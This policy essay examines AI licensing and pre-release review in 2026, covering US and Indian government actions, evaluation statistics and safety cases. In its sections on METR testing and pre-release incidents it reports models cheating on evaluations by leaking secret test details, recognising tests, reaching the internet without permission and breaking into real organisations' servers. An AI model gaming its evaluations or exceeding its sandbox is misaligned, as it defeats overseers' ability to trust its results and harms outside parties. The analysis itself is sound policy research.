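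Entrepreneurs protested, and Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the junior minister responsible, said the advisory was meant for large platforms, not start-ups. On 15 March the ministry replaced it with a version that asked companies to label unreliable models but no longer mentioned permission. The first version had not defined "under-tested", described any test or set a deadline for officials to answer. India never ran an approval system, so its experience shows only that a permission rule without those details is hard to defend.

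### From the "FDA for AI" to Executive Order 14409

In the United States, the change began with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. The next month, Hassett compared an executive order that the White House was studying to the FDA's approval of drugs.

The draft order did not fit his comparison because, according to Lennett (2026) in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, it already contained a clause ruling out mandatory licensing. Trump was about to sign it in late May, with AI executives already invited to the ceremony, when he called the event off. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had lobbied against the order overnight, and Sacks reportedly dismissed it as "just something doomers wanted". Trump said he did not want a "blocker" to America's lead over China.

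He signed a very similar text on 2 June. The draft would have given officials up to 90 days with a model, which some in the industry wanted to cut to 14. The final order gave them up to 30. Sean Cooksey of the lobbying firm BGR, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, thought Sacks had succeeded in delaying the order but "lost the war". He said the industry still feared that a voluntary system would become mandatory.

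The order, published as Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to set up a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities. The director of the NSA would use it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could:

- ask the government whether a model under development is a covered one;
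- give officials access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners";
- work with the government to choose those partners, who would use their early access to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The benchmark measures only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological virus but was mediocre at breaking into computers would not be covered. Yet biological weapons are on nearly every list of the harms that licensing is supposed to prevent. If Larch, the invented company with the faulty biological filters, had volunteered its model, the NSA might have said there was nothing to review.

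The 30 days come before the model goes to selected partners, and the order does not limit how long those partners may have the model before its public release. Trump also did not specify what happens if officials want more time. Because the scheme is voluntary, a developer could in theory release its model at any time.

Under the licensing clause, "Nothing in this section" shall be construed to authorise a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. Officials therefore cannot use the section to create a licence, but they keep any powers they have under other laws, which a later section expressly preserves. Another provision denies everyone a right to enforce the order against the government, so a developer could not go to court just because a review had lasted longer than 30 days.

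Early critics disagreed about how much it would do. Bernie Sanders said it did "almost nothing to protect Americans". Thierer, who had opposed licensing in 2023, called it a win for the "military-industrial complex" and expected officials to extend their control from model security to other matters, including content. Events over the next month supported Thierer's worry about how far officials would go more than they supported Sanders's criticism.

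### The export-control letter

On Friday 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Amodei in a letter that Anthropic now needed a licence to provide its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to any "foreign person" in the world, including its own foreign employees. The government never published the letter, but Bloomberg reported its contents.

Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, describes about 24 hours of confusion before the letter. Security researchers at Amazon reportedly found a way to get past the models' safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and the letter followed. Anthropic said the letter "did not provide specific details of its national security concern". Rasser adds that it is unclear whether anyone independent had checked Amazon's claim.

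Lutnick's letter did not forbid Americans to use the models, but Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by shutting them down for everyone, presumably because it could not quickly tell which users were foreign. Fable 5 became publicly available again on 30 June, after a shutdown of 18 days by Rasser's count and 19 by De Mooy's. Another account dates the return to 1 July.

The legal basis was doubtful. The government cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and its "deemed export" rules, which can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States as an export. Nobody had settled whether these rules apply to a person who only types questions into a model. According to a *Harvard Law Review* analysis that Rasser cites, the software itself never leaves the country when a foreigner uses a model on an American server.

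Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June, arguing that the government had no statute to rely on. It invoked the "major questions" doctrine, under which courts expect clear permission from Congress before an agency decides a matter of great economic or political importance. The Supreme Court had used that doctrine in February to strike down Trump's emergency tariffs. Fable 5 was back a week after Legion sued. When Rasser wrote in late July, the legal question was still open, but the government had already achieved whatever it wanted from the shutdown.

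Many people suspected retaliation. In March the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought limits on the use of its models, and the Pentagon official Emil Michael had called Amodei "a liar" with "a god-complex". Rasser does not rely on this theory, because he thinks even a sound security finding should go through a proper process. The secrecy also hurts the government, because even if Amazon's researchers had found something alarming, the public had no way to tell a justified emergency measure from revenge.

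### GPT-5.6 and the approved customers

The government asked OpenAI to limit its release but did not issue a legal order. On 26 June, while Anthropic's models were still unavailable, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 but gave it only to a small group of partners. It said it had previewed the model to the government and was starting with a limited release "at their request". Altman called this "bad news" in a post, because OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone that day.

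It is unclear who chose the customers. OpenAI said publicly that it had shared the partners' participation with the government, which suggests that it drew up the list and then told officials. But Altman told his staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026). *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) also describes customer-by-customer approval. If Altman's description was accurate, officials were deciding which companies could buy the product as well as when it could go on general sale.

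On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch of GPT-5.6. The restricted period had lasted 12 days. The order's 30-day limit did not apply to it, because that limit covers only the time before a model goes to its first partners, and GPT-5.6 had already reached them. De Mooy concludes that the rules did not specify when the 30 days start, what justifies an extension or what happens when they run out.

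Officials published no findings with either the restriction or the clearance. OpenAI may have fixed something during those 12 days, or officials may have become more comfortable. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the delay made anyone safer.

### The secret framework

The agencies met their 1 August deadline for the voluntary framework. On 3 August a White House official confirmed to CBS News that the framework was final but gave no details (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House also refused to disclose who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Lawmakers attacked the administration's strategy as "ad-hoc" (Tucker, 2026, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*), and several senators wrote to ask what the framework contained.

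Officials have good reasons to keep the benchmark's questions secret, as Britain's AISI does with its methods, but they could still publish the deadline, the grounds for holding a model back and the rules for choosing partners.

Secrecy also affected companies unequally. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that the big companies had read a preview of the framework, while open-source developers had largely missed it. Critics of licensing usually complain that small companies cannot afford to comply, but in this case small companies might not even have known what the rules were. A coalition of groups from the left and right wanted the White House to publish the framework.

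The list of trusted partners raises a similar problem. A bank with early access to a powerful model can find and repair weaknesses in its software before criminals get the same model, while a rival bank without access has to wait. De Mooy reports that about 100 organisations had access by August, under unpublished criteria. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described membership as perhaps "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America".

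The framework was still unpublished on 13 October. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asks which models it covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with other governments. The last question matters to Britain, whose testers had depended on early access from American companies.

### Since September

Two later releases show how companies behaved under the framework, though neither shows what would have happened if a company had refused. OpenAI put GPT-6 Astra, its first model with what it considered a critical level of hacking ability, through the government's review before releasing it in September. Altman said the process was not mandatory, adding, "But we of course did it" (NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra*). He may have meant that any responsible company would have done the same, or that refusing would have been too risky.

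On 30 September Google announced Gemini 4 Argon but released it only to a vetted group of cybersecurity experts, saying it wanted to prevent misuse by hackers. The company said it was voluntarily giving the government early access and wanted feedback from testers before a wider launch, according to Arab News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*. Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview in much the same way before any order existed, so Google might have been just as cautious without the framework.

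The White House seemed to be moving in the opposite direction. On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, a one-page accord that the White House also calls the Accord on Super Intelligence. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes its four layers of control. A company monitors its models during training and deployment, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. An outside auditor assesses both, and an independent board committee reviews the audits and makes sure that the problems are fixed.

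The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism and, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), gives officials no say over when a model goes on sale. Trump called it "tremendous self-policing". The law firm contrasts this light approach with the government scrutiny he had ordered in June.

On 4 October Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and gave it 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to recommend how to oversee the technology. Clayton wants the government to be "the cop on the beat" and is considering mandatory incident reports, but he also said officials should stay informed without "holding people back" (MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026)).

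The companies met the task force on 3 December and accepted dates for some of their promises. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), they agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January. Their independent board committees would also aim to meet by 31 January.

None of this replaced the June order. The day after that meeting, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) still described the administration's approach as a system of approval before release, which a new Senate bill, the MONITOR Act, would in effect write into law.

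### Is this licensing?

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Conner, writing for the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, accepts that no single step amounts to licensing. But he argues that the administration's actions together do, because they let it decide which standards a model must meet, who gets early access and when the public can have it. He thinks the export controls on Anthropic were an implicit threat to every other developer, and points out that OpenAI accepted restrictions of its own two weeks later.

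Dean Ball, who had worked in Trump's White House and contributed to its AI Action Plan, reached the same conclusion from the other side of politics. In *What Should Be Done*, a June essay in Hyperdimensional that he says does not represent OpenAI's views, he calls the voluntary programme "a de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". His main complaint is that nobody, including the officials who would grant the licence, knew how to obtain it.

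Ball considers the security concerns real and serious, and blames some officials and their allies for spending the previous year mocking them. When the government then became frightened by a model, it had few people who understood the technology and no standard to apply.

The administration responds that the process is voluntary, and the text of the June order supports this by ruling out the use of its framework as a licence. Trump has also repeatedly said that he does not want to slow the industry down. The shutdown of Anthropic's models is also hard to explain as punishment for refusing the review, because the framework did not exist until August and there was no formal process to refuse in June. Rasser traces the letter to a reported security flaw.

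Conner's argument can still hold despite this objection, because a company that has watched the government shut down a competitor's best product will take the next request seriously, whatever the motive for the shutdown. But the argument depends on what OpenAI would have done without that example, which nobody can observe. OpenAI might have complied anyway, since developers were already letting officials test their models before June, and it had federal contracts and a planned stock-market listing to protect.

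The test from the start of this debate is what happens if the government does nothing. After OpenAI accepted the request, GPT-5.6 was available only to its partners until officials agreed to a wider launch. Inaction would have kept it off the general market, so for that model the arrangement worked like approval before release. Fable 5 was already public and would have stayed public if officials had done nothing, so the letter was closer to a power to block. OpenAI volunteered GPT-6 Astra for review, so that case does not show which default applied. "De facto licensing" is therefore a fair description of the GPT-5.6 episode but a looser one of the whole arrangement.

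While GPT-5.6 was still restricted, Ball wrongly predicted that the government would refuse every request for a public release until it had a safety standard. Officials cleared the model more than three weeks before they finished the framework. This should reassure anyone who feared a permanent freeze, but it also supports his complaint about discretion, because officials apparently approved the release without a finished standard.

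### Approval without published rules

Drug approval, with which Hassett compared the plan, works quite differently:

| | Drug approval by the FDA | Review of frontier models in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | A statute | An executive order, informal requests and export controls |
| What the applicant must show | That the drug is safe and works, under a published legal standard | Unpublished |
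| Deadline | 180 days, or longer if the applicant agrees | Up to 30 days before partners get the model, and none before the public does |
| If the deadline passes | The drug stays off the market | Unspecified in the order |
| Reasons for refusal | The company can demand a hearing | No published duty to give any |
| Appeal | A federal court | None under the order, though a company can challenge export controls in court |

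The lack of a deadline may have mattered more than the delay itself. If a developer earns most of a model's revenue in the first four months, before competitors catch up, a 12-day restriction would cost it about 10% of that revenue and an 18-day shutdown about 15%. A large company could bear those losses, though they are substantial. A wait that could last 12 days or 120 is harder to manage, because the developer must rent computing power and sign up customers before it knows when it can sell. Ball warns that investors have paid for data centres on the assumption that American models will be sold worldwide, so an open-ended restriction could do harm beyond one company's finances.

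Delay can also reduce safety. Ball argues that a developer learns from large numbers of real users how to improve its safeguards, and that repairs to vulnerable software spread faster when more people have the best tools. A developer can learn some of this from a limited preview, but 100 carefully chosen organisations are unlikely to misuse a model in the ways millions of strangers would.

The lack of an appeal also affected who sued. The first lawsuit over the June shutdown came from one of Anthropic's customers, although Anthropic itself had lost two products. Salvador expected that needing approval for the next product would keep companies honest, but it can also make them reluctant to sue. Anthropic would soon need the government's goodwill for another model, and winning in court over Fable 5 might have hurt it more than losing 18 days of sales.

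Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. Conner imagines officials giving one party's national committee early access to a new model before an election and refusing the other, or holding back one company's model while releasing one from a competitor in which the president's family has invested. He offers no evidence that either has happened, but the public record would look much the same if it had.

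These failures count against approval by informal pressure, but we can learn much less from them about approval under a statute. Congress could publish the threshold, require written reasons, set a deadline and allow court review, as it has for medicines. The Fable 5 shutdown does not show that an agency bound by these rules would act on a rival's unverified claim.

The episode also offers only limited support for licensing. Officials cleared GPT-5.6 in 12 days, but outsiders do not know how thoroughly they examined it, so this does not show that a proper review could be that quick. The fact that no disaster occurred during the summer does not show that the restrictions prevented one. Only a handful of models went through the process, all from companies with strong reasons to stay on good terms with Washington, and one of those companies was already in a public fight with the Pentagon.

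Some of the problems would remain under a statute. A developer would still need the same agency's approval for its next model and would still hesitate before suing it. A president who wanted to punish a company could still appoint the people who review its models, although those reviewers would have to give a written reason that a judge could read.

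## Can tests show that a model is safe enough to approve?

A statute could give developers the deadline, written reasons and right of appeal that they lacked in 2026. It would also have to state what a developer must show to get approval, and the officials who reviewed models that year published no standard that it could copy. Supporters of approval before release think tests can provide such a standard, or will soon be able to. Many people who prefer a weaker rule think tests can show that a model is dangerous but cannot yet show that it is safe.

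In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Harvard researchers Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell asked what conditions an industry must meet for approval regulation to work there as it does for medicines. They define approval regulation as a regime in which a company must run tests before it takes a further step, such as releasing a product, and the regulator uses the results to decide whether to allow that step. President Biden's 2023 order does not qualify because it only required reports.

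The tests and the veto strengthen each other. A company that needs the regulator's consent has to run its tests the way the regulator wants, and it has to run more of them, because the regulator usually demands more evidence than the company would want for itself. Carpenter and Ezell point out that most of the cost of approval comes from these experiments, not from the agency's decision.

### Where the drug model fits badly

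For approval testing to work, a regulator has to know what the product is, who makes it, which harms to look for and whether the company ran the tests. Medicine meets these conditions fairly well. A drug is one molecule, insurers rarely pay for unlisted drugs, and researchers have studied for decades how drugs damage the liver. Carpenter and Ezell find that frontier AI meets fewer of the conditions.

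A model is less fixed than a drug molecule, because its developer can train it further and a customer can connect it to new tools, and either change may alter the risk. Evidence about a model is also harder to pool. Reports from thousands of patients who took the same pill can be combined, but if five companies have each modified a model, their incident reports may describe five different products. The companies that deploy a model may also choose its safeguards without knowing as much as the developer about how it works.

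Nobody knows the probabilities of some harms. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished between risks that people can put a number on and events that they can only list. Carpenter and Ezell think AI may be worse than Knight's second case, because some of its harms may not be on anyone's list. They compare red-teaming with the stress tests that financial firms ran before 2008, which did not include a bad enough fall in house prices. Carpenter and Ezell also warn against the opposite mistake of imposing the strictest rule whenever somebody can imagine the end of the world.

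Carpenter has since suggested a way to make some progress without a disaster to study. The US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and in an August 2026 article he proposed the same exercise for the most severe AI risks, according to his AI Frontiers author page, *Daniel Carpenter*. This would help a regulator estimate what a catastrophe would cost, but it is less clear that it would help estimate how likely a particular model is to cause one.

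Finally, a bad drug mostly injures the people who take it, while a model could help one user injure millions of other people, including in countries whose regulators never reviewed it. Carpenter and Ezell therefore think that agreement between governments matters much more for AI than for medicine.

Carpenter and Ezell do not conclude that approval is impossible. American drug law began in 1906, when the government gained the power to remove bad products but no general veto over new drugs. Stricter laws followed in 1938 and 1962 as pharmacology and statistics improved. Regulators could learn from lighter AI rules in the same way. Carpenter and Ezell also agree with Salvador that very large training runs may be hard to hide.

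The AI Now Institute (2024) hopes that an approval requirement would itself produce the missing science. The history of drug law only partly supports this, since the FDA's standards also depended on advances that cancer researchers and others made for their own reasons. *Certified Safe* also calls for preparatory work to be under way before approval is required. But Carpenter and Ezell admit that learning gradually has a serious drawback here, because there may be no recovering from the worst harm if it comes early.

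### A drug trial and a model evaluation

A drug trial enrols people with a particular disease under stated rules, so doctors know roughly which patients the result applies to. An AI evaluation samples tasks or requests that testers have written, and nobody has a list of the requests users will make after release. The choice of sample can greatly change the result. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of its own research tasks of two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. When OpenAI divided the work by type, however, the agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models. A tester who happened to pick monitoring tasks would report a far more capable agent. Misuse is even harder to test for, because malicious users keep searching for a request that works.

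The trial then measures an endpoint. Ideally this is something patients care about, such as survival, but in some fields regulators accept a stand-in that doctors can observe sooner, such as tumour size. A test for catastrophic harm always uses a stand-in, because nobody can let a model start an epidemic as a test. Researchers can compare tumour sizes with later deaths, but they have no AI-assisted epidemics to compare with scores on a virology test.

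The best-known stand-in for general ability is the "time horizon" used by the evaluator METR, the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. Even this measure depends on which tasks are included. When METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026, its estimates for existing models changed, mainly because of the new tasks and random variation between runs (METR 2026).

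A drug trial also has a control group, usually patients who receive a placebo or the standard treatment. The equivalent for a dangerous model would be people attempting the same work without it. Britain's AI Security Institute sometimes runs comparisons of this kind, but they can take weeks. METR relies on how long people took to do its tasks, and for some tasks it has only an estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong, found that a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people's times would move a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%.

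The same reanalysis found that the speed of improvement changed by less than 10% in every version. In a January note for METR (2026), one of the measure's main authors likewise stood by the long-run trend, but said he had no idea whether the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 was 3.5 hours or 6.5. The trend is useful for forecasting, but a regulator deciding on one model needs that model's horizon, which is the number METR is least sure of.

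The tablets in the pharmacy also contain the same molecule as the tablets in the trial, whereas users may find ways to get more capability out of a model months after its evaluation. Passing a danger test therefore means less than winning FDA approval. The FDA approves a drug when experts have evidence that it does what its label claims for the patients on the label, along with measured rates of the more common side effects. A model passes a danger test if the testers fail to make it do something dangerous in the time and with the access they have.

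### How many clean trials would be enough?

Suppose Larch, the invented company from earlier, has repaired the filters that stop its model from helping with a virus. Testers send 300 independent dangerous requests, and the filters stop every one. If the filters failed 1% of the time, the chance of 300 clean results in a row would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. The testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. In general, *n* clean trials support a failure rate below about 3/*n* at the same confidence level.

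| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Failures a day at that rate, with 100 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 1 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 100 |

At two minutes per answer, one person would need 100,000 hours, or about 50 years of full-time work, to check 3 million answers. A program could do it much faster, but if it wrongly flagged one answer in 10,000, people would still have to review 300 false alarms. One genuine failure would raise the number of trials needed for the same claim to about 4.7 million.

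METR has the same difficulty at a much lower standard. To measure which tasks a model can complete 99% of the time, it would need about 300 very different tasks in each range of task lengths, with faults in far fewer than 1% of them, but its whole set in January had 228 tasks.

The last column of the table overstates the danger, because most uses of a model are harmless. If one use in a million were a serious attempt to make a weapon, there would be 100 such attempts a day, and filters that failed 1% of the time would let through about one a day. Whoever got through would still need materials, skill and time. But a determined person would keep trying after a refusal, and someone who tried 100 independent wordings against the same filters would have a 63% chance of getting at least one answer.

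This arithmetic assumes that the trials resemble actual use. Larch's original filters failed one time in five against a particular rewording trick. A tester who knew the trick would almost certainly find the fault within 20 tries, but one who had not thought of it could run 3 million clean trials and learn nothing about it. The trials also have to be independent. If 300 requests are ten requests each reworded 30 times, the evidence may be closer to that from ten clean trials, which rule out only a failure rate above about 26%.

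Drug trials cannot rule out rare harms either. A Phase 3 trial of 3,000 patients in which nobody suffers liver failure shows only that the rate is probably below one in 1,000. The FDA still approves the drug and relies on doctors to report what happens next. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies. Medicine can tolerate missing rare harms in trials because a rare reaction usually harms one patient at a time and the early cases warn everyone else, but an AI regulator cannot count on a small early case to warn of an engineered pandemic.

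It takes much less evidence to show that a model is dangerous than to show that it is safe. Claude Mythos Preview finished the British institute's simulated network attack in three of ten attempts, which was enough to show that it could. Ten failures would have been much weaker evidence that it couldn't, since a model that succeeds a quarter of the time has about a 1 in 18 chance of failing all ten attempts.

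### Three estimates for one model

While models were weak, testers could often argue that a model was safe because it could not do much. In November 2025 METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. Even the top of that range was less than a working day. METR called the model a low-risk step beyond GPT-5, which it had already examined.

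Seven months later METR could not get a usable number when it ran GPT-5.6 Sol on its set of software tasks. It published the results on 26 June 2026, the day OpenAI announced GPT-5.6. According to METR (2026), the model's detected rate of cheating was higher than that of any public model it had tested with the same basic setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting a fault in the test or using a forbidden method instead of solving the task. In one case the model hid code in its trial submissions that revealed details of the secret tests used to mark its work. In another it extracted source code containing the expected answer.

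The estimate depended on how METR scored these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, and 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. If a law had required extra safeguards for any model with a horizon above 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would have been exempt under METR's usual method and covered under either of the others.

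Each method has reasonable arguments for it. METR normally counts breaking the test as a failure because a model that gets the answer that way has not shown that it can do the work. But a regulator worried about hacking might consider breaking the test the more relevant skill. The seemingly neutral method of discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks from which it learns most about a strong model.

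METR still concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals and would not make fully automated AI research possible, based on the general trend and other benchmark results that OpenAI had shared. This may well have been right, but it rested on expert judgement rather than on the test.

The cheating is also hard to interpret as evidence about safety. METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was so open, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice anything worse. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, in case training had taught the model to hide its misbehaviour. By contrast, fewer side effects in a drug trial are good news. METR also observed the model reasoning about the evaluation environment, so some models may recognise a test and behave differently in ordinary use.

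METR has since tried to make its measure harder for models to outgrow. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful.

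Models are still much better at work that a computer can mark automatically, such as code, and this matters for the choice of what to regulate. Hacking is fairly easy to test, because the model either gets into the network or does not. Testing whether a model could help somebody plan an attack over several months requires human judges, who may disagree.

### Judging the whole safety case

Supporters of approval can reply that a regulator can ask for a safety case instead of relying on a score. A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain has required safety cases from offshore oil platform operators since the 1990s, and Marcus asked for something similar in 2023.

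A safety case can combine several modest pieces of evidence to support a strong claim. Suppose 300 trials without a failure show that Larch's filters miss less than 1% of dangerous requests, and another 300 show that its staff and monitoring software miss less than 1% of those that get through. If the two protections fail independently, fewer than about one in 10,000 dangerous requests gets past both. Larch has supported that claim with 600 trials instead of the 30,000 needed to test it directly, though with slightly less confidence, because both estimates have to hold.

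The weak point is the assumption that the filters and monitors fail independently. A user who disguises a request well enough to fool the filters may fool the monitors for the same reason. If the monitors miss half of the disguised requests, one dangerous request in 200 gets through, 50 times as many as if the failures were independent. Reviewers would have to question that assumption, and a good safety case would identify it for them.

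METR has moved further in this direction than any other evaluator, at least in public. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* recommends assessing the developer as well as its model. Assessors would examine incidents inside the company, whether training might be hiding signs of worse behaviour, whether the company's own AI agents could do serious damage undetected, and how much AI is speeding up the company's research. According to METR's *Featured Research*, between October 2025 and May 2026 METR also reviewed two of Anthropic's reports on the risk of sabotage by its models and part of a third report, on automated research.

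These exercises do not yet provide an adequate basis for approval. They mostly concern loss of control and automated research, so a regulator would learn little from them about pathogen risks. They also depend on what the developer allows. OpenAI could have stopped METR from publishing conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol that relied on private information. METR says OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions, but it warned the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

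The most thorough published attempt, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), ran into a similar limit. Anthropic gave METR deep access and let it publish its main conclusions about risk, but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. A government reviewer could read the full version, so secrecy would not prevent an approval decision. But full access did not settle the question, because much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to put it together.

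Risk management does not yet offer a ready-made standard. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) notes that most AI standards predate general-purpose models and that most organisations do not list the ways people might misuse their systems. A safety case can only address dangers that someone has listed. It also needs a level of risk that counts as acceptable, and reviewers who disagree about that level could reach opposite decisions on the same case.

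### What follows if tests stay weak

With today's tests, a legislature that required developers to prove a catastrophe extremely unlikely would come close to banning new frontier models. Some supporters of approval would accept that result and wait for better tests. The others need an easier standard. An agency could approve models that are plainly too weak to cause a catastrophe, as METR judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be, or models that add little to the danger from those already on sale. Under the second standard, small increases could add up. If an agency approved five models in a row, each 20% more capable than the one before, the fifth would be about two and a half times as capable as the model on sale at the start.

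When tests are weak, a power to block models works better than a requirement for prior approval, because one convincing demonstration of danger can justify a halt. But several of the American proposals would also require the danger to be imminent, which a laboratory result may not show.

Advisory testing requires the least scientific certainty, but developers can more easily dismiss an uncertain warning. Weak tests also support Lyons's objection that an official certificate would give false reassurance. But they are not a reason to leave the decision to developers, who have no firmer basis for judging a model safe to release unless they have better tests.

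## Is release the right moment to intervene?

Approval before release protects the public only if a model does little harm before then. Anderljung and colleagues doubted this in 2023, so they raised the possibility of licensing development too. Somebody could steal or leak a model before its release. Developers also let contractors test new models and let their own staff use them before release. And a company might never release a model, but use it privately to develop inventions that it then sells.

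An approval rule can lengthen this early period. In the earlier example, Larch finishes its model on 1 March and releases it on 1 August, after the review. During those five months, Larch's staff can use the model without the filters that the reviewers are testing, unless the law forbids it. Under Anthropic's draft bill, that period would be two weeks.

To hold a development licence, a company might have to protect its models from theft, keep a register of risks and incidents, and assess the risks before each new training run. Anderljung and colleagues cite two American precedents. An experimental aircraft needs a special certificate before test flights, and then flies under restrictions. Under the Federal Select Agent Program, most people who possess certain dangerous germs or toxins must register with the government, undergo security checks and accept inspections, even if they never sell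 anything. The germ rules are a useful model for AI because officials check whether the laboratory can contain the germ, and do not have to decide whether the germ is safe.

The paper has less evidence of theft. It describes a leak of Meta's LLaMA model in February 2023. Meta offered the model's parameters to researchers who applied, and within a week users had posted them on several websites. But Meta had already shared the model with outsiders, so an approval rule could have covered this case if it counted sharing with selected researchers as a release.

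### What went wrong before release in 2026

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while the company was testing its models' hacking ability. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained some private data. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, though agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

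Approval before release would not have applied to the research model. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported in July that OpenAI had first described it as a pre-release model, but even if the company had planned to sell it, the review would have come after the break-in. GPT-5.6 is a harder case for supporters of approval, because officials had cleared it for a broad launch by 8 July, three days before the agents got into Hugging Face's servers. Customers received the model with safeguards that OpenAI did not use in its own test. OpenAI later found that the standard ChatGPT setup could make a model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in the same test.

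Whether a development licence would have applied depends on its wording. OpenAI began training the research model in May or June, but the break-in happened during an evaluation. If the licence covered only training, neither it nor a release approval would have applied. Salvador's plan would close this gap by banning any use the agency has not approved, even inside the company.

Even if a licence had applied, it might not have prevented the break-in. OpenAI had tested the closed environment in which its agents worked, and an official reading the company's plans in April would probably have trusted it too. A better chance to intervene came in late May, about six weeks before the break-in, when an OpenAI team noticed that an agent had reached the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had failed to act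 on several such signs. If a licence had required OpenAI to report them promptly, an inspector could have asked why the tests were continuing. OpenAI says its current monitoring software would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but that may be optimistic because the company made the estimate after studying what went wrong.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, Anthropic's models had entered the systems of three real organisations. In the most serious case, a model reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions. The test machines were connected to the internet, although the instructions told the models they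 were not, because Anthropic and its outside testing partner, Irregular, had misunderstood each other about the setup.

One of the three models was an internal research model that Anthropic did not intend for general release, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), so approval before release would not have applied to it. Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 would have needed approval as products, but that approval would not have governed how anyone tested them. Requiring approval might even have led to more accidents, because reviewers would want more tests like these, with safeguards switched off. Government tests can also go wrong, as the unauthorised actions in the British institute's hacking tests showed.

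A development licence could have covered Anthropic's tests if it also bound partners such as Irregular. An inspector who only read the paperwork would have missed the fault, because both companies believed the machines were offline. Reading 1,000 of the 141,006 transcripts at random would have given an inspector only about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six runs. To find the fault, an inspector would have had to try reaching the internet from a test machine or require software that monitored every run.

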